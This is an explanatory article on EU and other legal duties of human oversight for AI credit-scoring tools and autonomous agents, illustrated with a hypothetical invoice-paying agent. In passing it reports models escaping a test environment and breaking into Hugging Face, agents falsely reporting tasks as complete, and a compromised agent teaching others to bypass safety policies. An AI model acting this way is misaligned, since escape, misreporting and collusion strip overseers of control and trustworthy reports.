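# Human Oversight Duties for Autonomous AI Systems and the Powers to Enforce Them

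## What human oversight and its enforcement mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor, understand, correct and stop an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the safeguard on which every regime relies, with examples ranging from EU data protection law to the Indian judgment on the Aadhaar identity system. The most prominent oversight duties are in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems, which are used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, where they can seriously harm people. When a company neglects its duties or a system gets out of control, enforcement means inspections, fines, and orders to restrict the system or switch it off.

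The EU wrote its AI Act before autonomous AI systems came into wide use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that rules of this kind assume a human user always stands between an AI system and its effects, and that autonomous systems break this assumption. The mismatch became urgent in 2026. Products that run code and manage files by themselves were already on general sale, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes, while the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that in the same week two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order such systems to be switched off.

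### Tools that advise and agents that act

A decision-support tool gives a score, a forecast or a recommendation, and a person then decides. At a hypothetical bank, for example, a system reads a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a credit score between 0 and 100. A loan officer considers the score along with the rest of the file and grants or refuses the loan. Nothing happens to the applicant until the officer acts.

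An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools without a person performing each act. Most agents now under discussion are built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot pay a bill or delete a file by itself. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, gives it a goal, instructions and a list of available tools, such as a database search or a payment service. The model then produces a request to use one of those tools, with the details filled in. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the harness stops the process. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces the cycle to three steps: gather context, take action and observe the outcome. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*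 (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, adds two components: a memory in which the agent may keep information, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents.

Suppose a company's finance department runs such an agent with one goal, to pay valid invoices on time. The agent has access to the inbox, the purchase orders, the delivery records, the ledger and the company's bank account. An invoice for €4,200 arrives for thirty office chairs, and the agent handles it without any employee taking part. The model requests a search of the purchase orders, and the search tool returns a matching order. It then requests the delivery record, which shows that thirty chairs came on Tuesday. It requests a transfer of €4,200, the bank's system confirms the transfer, and a last request enters the payment in the ledger.

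*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the move from decision-support tools to agents as a shift in who makes the decisions. A person using a decision-support tool keeps the final say, while an agent makes most routine decisions itself and people handle the exceptions. A bad credit score typically does harm when a loan officer misreads it or trusts it too much, but a bad payment made by an agent does harm directly. The harm may also come from a series of decisions rather than a single bad output. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude found out which drinks people wanted and adjusted the stock, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money.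 An overseer (the person assigned to watch a system and intervene in it) who checked one sale in twenty could easily have missed the pattern.

There is no sharp line between a tool and an agent. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a system that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls such arrangements "quasi-automation" and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendation treat the system as if it operated autonomously. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The European Commission's *How are AI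 agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that people use the term "agent" inconsistently, but finds they broadly agree that an agent, at a minimum, processes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and the AI Act's own definition of an AI system speaks of "varying levels of autonomy". Engineers have ranked those levels for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, which they name after the role left to the user. Applied to the invoice agent, their scale looks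 like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens in the finance department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the invoices and asks the agent to look up an order or draft a payment |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the invoices between them, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for preferences and advice along the way |
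| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the clerk only for a blocker, such as a missing password or a payment that needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log and has an emergency off-switch |

The same model with the same tools can run at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. That matters for regulation because a developer (the organisation that builds the system) or a deployer (the organisation that uses it) has chosen the level and can answer for the choice. IMDA's guidance has four degrees instead of five and distinguishes some of them by when payments need approval. At one degree the agent needs approval for any payment, and at the next only for payments above a set amount.

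The range of actions an agent is permitted to take, which IMDA calls its action-space, is separate from how independently it works. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but a very small action-space. An agent with a dozen powerful tools that keeps stopping to ask is the opposite case. The company could make its invoice agent far less dangerous without adding any human checks by letting it read the bank account but not pay from it.

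The level can also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "graduated autonomy", under which a deployer relaxes the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. A weakness of the scales is that oversight at level 4 depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that among their open questions. A regulator can learn from the "approver" label what the designer intended, but the agent may not always behave that way.

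### Approval, supervision and command

People can oversee a system in three ways. Under approval, a person must consent before each act. Under supervision, the system acts by default while a person watches and has the right to interrupt. Under command, a person sets the goals and limits within which the system may act, and decides whether to use it at all. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI call these human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

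The "loop" terms often cause confusion. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System*, for example, uses "human-in-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the machine decides and people step in selectively, which most writers would call "on the loop". Baum and Laux suggest a better test, which is to ask what causes the output. Approval works as a gate, because no output can take effect without the person's contribution. Supervision works as a switch, because the process runs to its end unless the person prevents or changes it. They place the dividing line between two adjacent levels of an older ten-step scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts anyway. The two levels produce opposite results when the human does nothing. If a finance clerk goes home ill, a system that needs the clerk's approval makes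 no payments, while one that pays at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels makes them all.

Command does not require the clerk to be present. The finance director decides that the invoice agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list and no more than €20,000 a day, reads a monthly report, and tightens or loosens the limits accordingly. Baum and Laux describe something close to this as "anticipatory" control, and illustrate it with a self-driving car. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can set the distance at which the brakes engage, review how the car behaved, and adjust the setting. They expect this kind of control to remain workable for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for a person to monitor. However, the director must foresee which actions need limits.

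Each form of oversight has a drawback. Approval, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is the strongest and slowest form, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Supervision is efficient, but the supervisor's attention fades. Command, which the book calls "over the loop", works at any volume, but harm to an individual is detected late. For long chains of actions, the *Singapore Consensus* says that approving every action becomes impossible and recommends placing human decisions at set points according to each action's risk and reversibility. A sensible company would combine the forms. It might let its agent pay known suppliers under a daily cap, have a clerk monitor the payments, and require a signature whenever a supplier's bank details change.

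Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor operations and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Under this definition, a clerk who approves 400 payments a morning without reading them is not an overseer, even though the payment process requires the clerk's approval. Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always external to the process, so an approver as such never counts. That seems too strict for practical purposes, and the *Singapore Consensus*, like most people who write about the subject, counts approval checkpoints as oversight. But their concern is sound, because a loan officer who makes a decision is also the one person expected to notice when the credit score is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same dual role with agents, which ask for approval from the user who gave them the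 task. Baum and Laux's remedy is a second, independent person who reviews the pattern of decisions.

### Duty, control, penalty and power

When people talk about "keeping humans in control", they often conflate four things that a law has to provide separately. A duty to oversee requires a developer or deployer to arrange for people to watch and correct a system. A stop control is the technical means of interrupting, limiting or shutting down the system. A penalty is what an authority or court imposes after a breach. A stop power is a public body's legal authority to order a system to be limited, suspended or shut down, which it can use while the harm is still going on.

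Suppose that on a Friday evening a fraudster sends the invented company two hundred invoices in the name of a real supplier, and the invoice agent begins to pay them. The company has assigned an overseer, as the law requires, but the software has no way to halt a batch once it is running. The clerk on duty can see the payments going out but cannot stop them, so the company has met its duty to assign an overseer without giving that person control.

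A pause button does little good if nobody has a duty to oversee the software. Even if the button works perfectly, there may be nobody there to press it on a Friday evening, because nobody is required to be.

Some months later, a regulator fines the company under a general rule on careless payment controls. This penalty may well make other companies more careful, which is its purpose, but the regulator had no authority to halt anything on the Friday. If the law were changed again so that an authority could order any agent suspended while it was causing serious loss, whether or not the company had broken a rule, the authority would have a stop power that required no breach and imposed no fine. This power is also the most dependent of the four, because the order goes to the company and not to the software. If the company has no stop control, or nobody answers the telephone, the payments continue.

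The distinction helps explain how two seemingly opposed claims in the literature can both be right. Cihon, in *Chilling autonomy*, argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give policymakers the tools to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators lack suitable tools to oversee agents and, where necessary, intervene. Liability and criminal law work mainly through duties and the prospect of a penalty, and a legal system can have plenty of those while no public body has the authority or the technical means to stop an agent at short notice.

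## Oversight duties for tools that advise a human decision-maker

Two EU laws apply when a loan officer uses a credit score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so its restrictions depend largely on whether a person is really deciding. To improve the quality of oversight, the AI Act adds duties about how a developer builds the scoring system and whom the bank puts in charge of it.

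### What the developer must build

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs how systems are designed. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force since 27 July 2026. A developer ("provider" in the Act) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and when the deployer misuses it in a way the developer could reasonably have foreseen. A plausible example of such misuse is a lender using a score designed for car loans to screen tenants.

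The developer must supply the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities. At the hypothetical bank, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | At the loan desk |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the score is less reliable for people with irregular incomes, and notices when a whole week's scores come out oddly low |
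| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it | Training and the screen itself remind the officer that a precise-looking 34 can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether 34 means a 34% chance of repayment or a place in a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer grants the loan despite the 34 |
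| Intervene in the system, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | The officer halts the scoring, and waiting applications go to colleagues who assess them by hand |

The stop procedure has to halt the system in a "safe state", where it does no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done. This is easy for a credit-scoring system, because stopping it doesn't directly harm anyone.

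Article 14's wording is weaker than the table may suggest. It requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not oblige the loan officer to do any of them. It also mentions only awareness of automation bias, not resisting it. However, a developer could not safely rely on a warning in the manual alone, because the article's opening paragraph requires that people can oversee the system effectively. It is hard to predict how much weight a court or regulator will give to the word "effectively".

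Article 14 allows a developer to build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, to identify measures before the sale for the deployer to carry out, or to do both. For the bank, a built-in measure might be a lock that prevents the software from sending a refusal letter until an officer has entered a decision. A measure for the bank to carry out might be a rule that a second officer reviews refusals close to the cut-off. Because the developer chooses both kinds of measure, it has some room to leave the expensive work to the deployer. That room is limited by the requirement that the measures be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which it operates.

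Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes what the built-in measures might include. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, it lists operational constraints that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, divides the work in a similar way in its non-binding guide. The deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets and writes the oversight procedure, and the developer builds the mechanisms that make this arrangement possible.

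A special rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The burden is fairly light under Recital 73. The two people may belong to the same organisation or different ones, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic entries in the system's log can be enough to record their checks.

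The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because a wrong match in those settings can end in an arrest or a refusal at the border. The European Commission's *Article 26* provides some protection by prohibiting police who use such a system on previously recorded material from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output.

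### Whom the bank must put in charge

Even a well-designed system needs a competent person to oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

Authority is probably the hardest of these to show. Suppose the bank's officers may depart from the score only with a manager's written permission, and the manager grants it twice a year. The officers could judge credit very well and still lack the authority that Article 26 requires. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight, but a chart does not show that anyone trained the officer or that the officer can overrule the system.

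Article 26 also requires the bank to follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell loan applicants that it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

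A bank that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law automatically fulfils the duty to monitor. This provision covers only monitoring, so the bank must still appoint overseers with the necessary competence and authority.

### What binds today

None of these duties binds the bank yet. The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

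Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers all identical copies of a system, so a developer that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring system in November 2027 can sell more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Lenders periodically refit their credit models to new data, so whether those models stay exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat refitting as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in any case on 2 August 2030.

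According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency rules already apply. So does a duty to promote "AI literacy" among staff, the closest thing to an oversight duty that the Act currently imposes on the bank. Developers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. For now, an applicant who wants a person to decide on her loan has to rely on the GDPR.

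### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

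The *SCHUFA* judgment made it harder to avoid this rule by having someone sign off on whatever the machine produces. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to court.

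In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a bank took the final step of refusing the loan. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. The processing was automated because software at SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced the score by profiling, which means evaluating a person by automatic analysis of personal data. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role" in the refusal and met the condition on effects.

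The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain to OQ how its scoring worked. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a breach does not depend on whether the applicant complains. An agency whose scores have this determining role therefore needs one of the three exceptions to produce them lawfully.

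A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how the bank behaved. The same score could be an automated decision if the lender nearly always follows it, but only advice if the lender weighs it against other evidence. A credit agency's legal duties therefore depend on what its customers do, which is awkward for the agency. The judgment also dealt with two separate companies. A bank that calculates its own scores is answerable for both the score and the refusal, and the dispute is more likely to be about whether the loan officer contributed anything to the result.

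The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group critical of the plan, describes it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once the Parliament has a position too (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the present Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment continue to apply.

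### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

British and Californian rules deal more directly with people who approve automated decisions without really reviewing them. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers can add detail by regulation.

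Failing the UK test also has different consequences from failing the EU one. British law now generally permits solely automated decisions that do not involve sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender that fails the test therefore mainly takes on these duties to the applicant, while an EU lender that fails the equivalent test needs an exception before it may decide this way.

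California has gone further in spelling out what the human must do. Regulations finalized in September 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business's technology falls outside that definition only if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. Businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. Much of the data that banks hold is exempt from the privacy law because federal financial-privacy rules cover it, so the test may never apply to a Californian loan officer. It is still the clearest of these definitions, and a European bank could reasonably use it to train its staff.

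### The loan officer's file

Suppose the high-risk duties have begun to apply, and a self-employed decorator applies to the bank for a €15,000 loan. The system gives her a score of 34, and the bank's guideline is to refuse anyone below 40. Her income is irregular, but she has never missed a payment.

Article 14 requires that, before deciding, the officer have information that allows them to interpret the score of 34 and know the system's relevant limitations, including any weakness with irregular incomes. AESIA's guide gives a comparable example, a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive. Officials receive plain-language information on how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families. The system can also explain to a family why it proposed a refusal and what would have changed the result. The guide is not binding, but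 a loan officer with that much information could challenge the score.

The officer may also reject the score. Article 14 requires that an overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", so the bank cannot lawfully buy a system that turns every score below 40 into a refusal. It can keep 40 as a guideline. If the officers learn that overrides damage their appraisals, however, they will be reluctant to override scores, and the bank would struggle to show that they have the authority Article 26 requires.

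The record-keeping duty is narrower than most people would expect. Article 26 requires the bank to keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and banks file them with their financial services records. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the officer to record why she followed or rejected the score. AESIA recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did in each case. This takes little effort and lets a bank or regulator count how often officers disagree with the system.

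Suppose the count shows 1,000 applicants below the cut-off, of whom the officers refused 994. That resembles the "almost all cases" of the *SCHUFA* judgment, but it is not proof, because careful officers will usually agree with a good score. AESIA's guide offers a way to distinguish careful agreement from automatic agreement. The developer builds in a "forced error" mode, which produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, and the bank checks whether its staff catch them. For the aid system, the planted error is an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. At the bank, it could be a score of 12 for an applicant with high earnings and no debts. An officer who refuses that applicant is not exercising much judgement over real applicants. AESIA would confine this mode to testing and training, because planting errors in live operation could cause actual mistakes.

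None of the four rules sets a minimum number of minutes per file or an acceptable rate of disagreement, but together they allow a reasonable judgement about the decorator's case. The officer's signature should count if she understood the score, looked at the payment history herself and could have granted the loan without asking anyone. It should not count if she saw only the number, could not have changed the result, or approved a batch of refusals without opening the files.

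An officer who signs off without reviewing the file can create different results under the two EU laws. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the bank to appoint a competent person with authority, and the bank may well have met that duty even if the officer it appointed clicks through her files. Under the GDPR, the decorator could argue that nobody really decided on her application. If she is right, the bank needs an exception, and it owes her human intervention if it relies on her consent or on the needs of the contract. The AI Act's test is easier to check from documents, but the GDPR's test of whether a person really decided is closer to what the decorator cares about.

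### A person between output and effect

The wording of these rules reflects the assumption, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, that a person stands between a system and its effects. Article 14 refers to an "output" that the overseer can interpret and then disregard or reverse, which presupposes that a person can read the output and has time to do so. The British and Californian tests depend on a human contribution to an identifiable decision. AESIA takes the assumption furthest by generally recommending that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It is reluctant to accept review after the fact because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse.

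Article 14 covers more than advisory tools. It takes account of the system's "level of autonomy", and its stop procedure would make little sense if every system waited for a person to act. The warning about automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that inform human decisions, which implies that the drafters had other systems in mind too. Even so, four of the five abilities are easiest to exercise when a person sees the system's output before it takes effect.

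When a decision is fully automated, the GDPR's main remedy is human review afterwards. This can work quite well for the decorator. If the bank automatically refuses her on Monday, an officer can look at her payment history on Thursday and lend her the €15,000 after all. But the delay may have lost her a job that she needed the money to start.

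## How the duties change when an AI agent acts by itself

The bank can reverse its refusal on Thursday because it still has the money. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster on Monday, a clerk who reviews the payment on Thursday can only try to get the money back. The two systems differ on five points that matter for oversight:

| | Credit score | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the last act | The loan officer, who grants or refuses the loan | The agent, through its payment tool |
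| How long a person has to review it | As long as the officer keeps the file open | Seconds, unless the designer builds in a pause |
| What there is to review | One number about one applicant | A chain of searches, messages, payments and ledger entries |
| Whether anyone can undo the effect | Yes, the officer can discard the score before it affects anyone | A ledger entry, yes; a transfer, only if the bank or the recipient helps |
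| Who takes part | The developer of the scoring system and the bank | The model's developer, the agent's developer, the company, its bank and perhaps the suppliers' own agents |

The chain of acts is probably the hardest of these for an overseer, because every act in it can look harmless. Henri Sirkkavaara gives an example in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum that the European Commission hosts. An agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each act would pass a reasonable safety check, but in sequence they are a typical pattern of data theft. In the finance department, the equivalent might be an e-mail that asks the agent to update a supplier's bank details, followed a week later by an ordinary invoice. The update is routine and the payment matches the record, but the money goes to a stranger. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes rules that apply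 to the agent's whole path of actions. One rule could block any payment to an account whose details changed in the past month.

An overseer also needs a source of information other than the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites research in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the underlying system showed they had not. A clerk who reads only the invoice agent's daily summary could miss the same failure, so she should compare the summary with the bank statement. The research also found that one compromised agent used ordinary messages to teach others to bypass safety policies.

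With so many participants, none has all the relevant information. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone builds the model into an agent with particular tools. The company knows its suppliers and its bank account, but very little about the model.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover an agent just because the agent acts by itself. The European Commission states that agents are not a separate category under the Act. The definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model (a model usable for many tasks and built into many products) already cover them, so the ordinary rules apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

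Under the ordinary rules, software that is not part of a regulated product is classified by its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition of that purpose as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The system is high-risk if that purpose includes a use on a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

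Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent sold only for that purpose could pay out half a million euros a month without Article 14 applying to it, while a system that ranks twenty job applicants would normally have to comply in full. Under the Act, a high-risk system's autonomy affects how much oversight it needs, but autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk. This is a serious gap in a law about oversight, although it also spares many harmless agents from heavy duties.

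Many vendors sell agents for general office work. Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor's materials present an agent as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the agent is high-risk. If the vendor's advertising shows the agent sorting CVs, forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service does not change this. Under this reading, the company's invoice agent could be high-risk even if the company uses it only for invoices.

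Under the European Commission's guidelines, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human approval step, because that step does not change the system's purpose. The Act does exempt some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not profile people, and human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. A vendor also cannot avoid the category by splitting a hiring system into one agent that reads CVs, one that scores them and one that sends invitations. The guidelines treat the agents as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose together.

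Small differences in the task can still change whether a use is high-risk. Suppose the finance department also lets its agent decide which customers may pay on credit. Assessing companies by their balance sheets is not on the high-risk list, but checking a self-employed customer's personal finances is, because it evaluates a person's creditworthiness.

None of this is settled law, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission set 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page), and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

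### When the company becomes the provider

The company may also take on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk.

Suppose the human resources department borrows the invoice agent to rank applicants for a bookkeeping job. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reasons that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. The draft guidelines look first at what the vendor told its customers. Their approach fits the Act's definition better, since that definition refers to the use the provider intends. If the guidelines are right, the vendor's own materials largely determine who must design the oversight:

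| The vendor's materials | Who is the provider when the company ranks applicants | What the vendor owes the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the agent for any office task | The vendor, because the agent was high-risk from the start | A system that meets Article 14 |
| Offer it only for invoices and say nothing about changing its use | The company | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
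| Offer it only for invoices and clearly state that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system | The company | No duty to cooperate under the rule on changed purposes |

In the last case, the company must build effective oversight into an agent that someone else designed, without a right to the documents that explain how the agent fails. Another part of Article 25 requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access, but a vendor that has forbidden this use has little reason to sign such an agreement. The company would be sensible not to use the invoice agent on job applicants.

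The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply. A company that replaces the model inside a high-risk agent, or connects the agent to a new payment service, may not know whether it has become the provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank with corporate members, reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this question and on how companies along the supply chain share responsibility.

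### What the model's developer must do instead

If the invoice agent is not high-risk, most of the relevant duties in the Act fall on the developer of its underlying model. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in classifying it this way.

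A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of such models can comply. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a developer that follows it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does. The developer must test the model in realistic conditions, including with the tools and surrounding software that turn it into an agent. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

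The Code also covers people, but only those inside the developer's company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that the developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is useful corporate governance, but these people will not notice problems in an agent's daily work, such as a strange invoice.

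The Code treats a model's ability to evade oversight as a source of risk. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that it contains no specific measures for controlling agents, such as model-level emergency stops, and only briefly mentions making the model's reasoning transparent. They also argue that model developers do not have to disclose enough for the agent's developer to fulfil Article 14. The company's payments may therefore depend on a model whose developer has tested it for catastrophic risks but has no specific duty to check how often the model confuses suppliers with similar names.

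Transparency rules apply to the invoice agent too. The European Commission (2026) named AI agents alongside chatbots when it published guidelines on these rules, which took effect in August 2026. If the agent e-mails a supplier's bookkeeper to ask about a missing delivery, its developer must ensure that she knows she is dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

### Whether Article 14 fits an agent

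Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether Article 14 could work if the vendor's advertising made the invoice agent high-risk and the duties had begun to apply.

The argument that Article 14 can cover AI agents starts from its references to autonomy and a stop procedure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, will have to address agents when it turns the duties on logging, transparency and oversight into technical requirements. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can oversee an agent effectively by repeatedly specifying what it may do, supervising it while it runs, inspecting what it did and revising the specification. The paper matches the design features this cycle requires to the abilities listed in Article 14, and suggests that planning the cycle could be the deployer's duty under Article 26.

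Stefano Valente takes the opposite view in *The Interposition Problem*, another post on the Commission's forum. He argues that Article 14 assumes a person reviews a recommendation before acting, whereas an agent acts first and a person reviews the result later, if at all. He thinks the oversight arrangements need a redesign. Gardhouse and colleagues make a narrower objection. They argue that Article 14 assumes a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and someone can halt or reverse its actions, and that both are often doubtful with agents.

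Both sides are partly right, as the invoice agent shows. If it sends an instant transfer in the euro area, the money reaches the recipient within ten seconds. The clerk can read the log and understand the payment, but she cannot disregard it, because it has already happened, and she cannot override it within ten seconds if she has not yet heard of it. A stop button would prevent only later payments, and whether she can reverse this one depends on the recipient.

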